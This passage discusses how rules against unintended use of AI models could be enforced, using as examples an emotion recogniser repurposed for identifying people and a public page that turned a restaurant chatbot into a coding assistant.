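To identify people from an emotion recogniser's scores, an organisation must keep at least one labelled photograph of each person and software that compares the scores, neither of which is needed to recognise emotions. An inspector with access to the organisation's computers can look for both, and an employee can report them. Lawmakers could make the inspector's job easier by banning the storage of scores, or by requiring suppliers to deliver the model in a sealed unit that returns only the emotion label. Anyone who broke into the unit would leave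 evidence. Such rules are enforceable because they concern files and equipment, whereas a bare ban on identification concerns how people use the scores after reading them.

A company that hosts a model for the public has no right to search users' computers. It can write inspection rights into contracts with large customers, but not with someone using a free chat window. For free users, a rule against unintended use mostly gives the company grounds to close an account if it finds evidence some other way. In the Chipotle case, the evidence was a public web page with instructions and Chipotle's brand colours. A developer who had kept the adapter private would have broken the same clause, but Chipotle would have had to pick out the coding questions from ordinary food orders.
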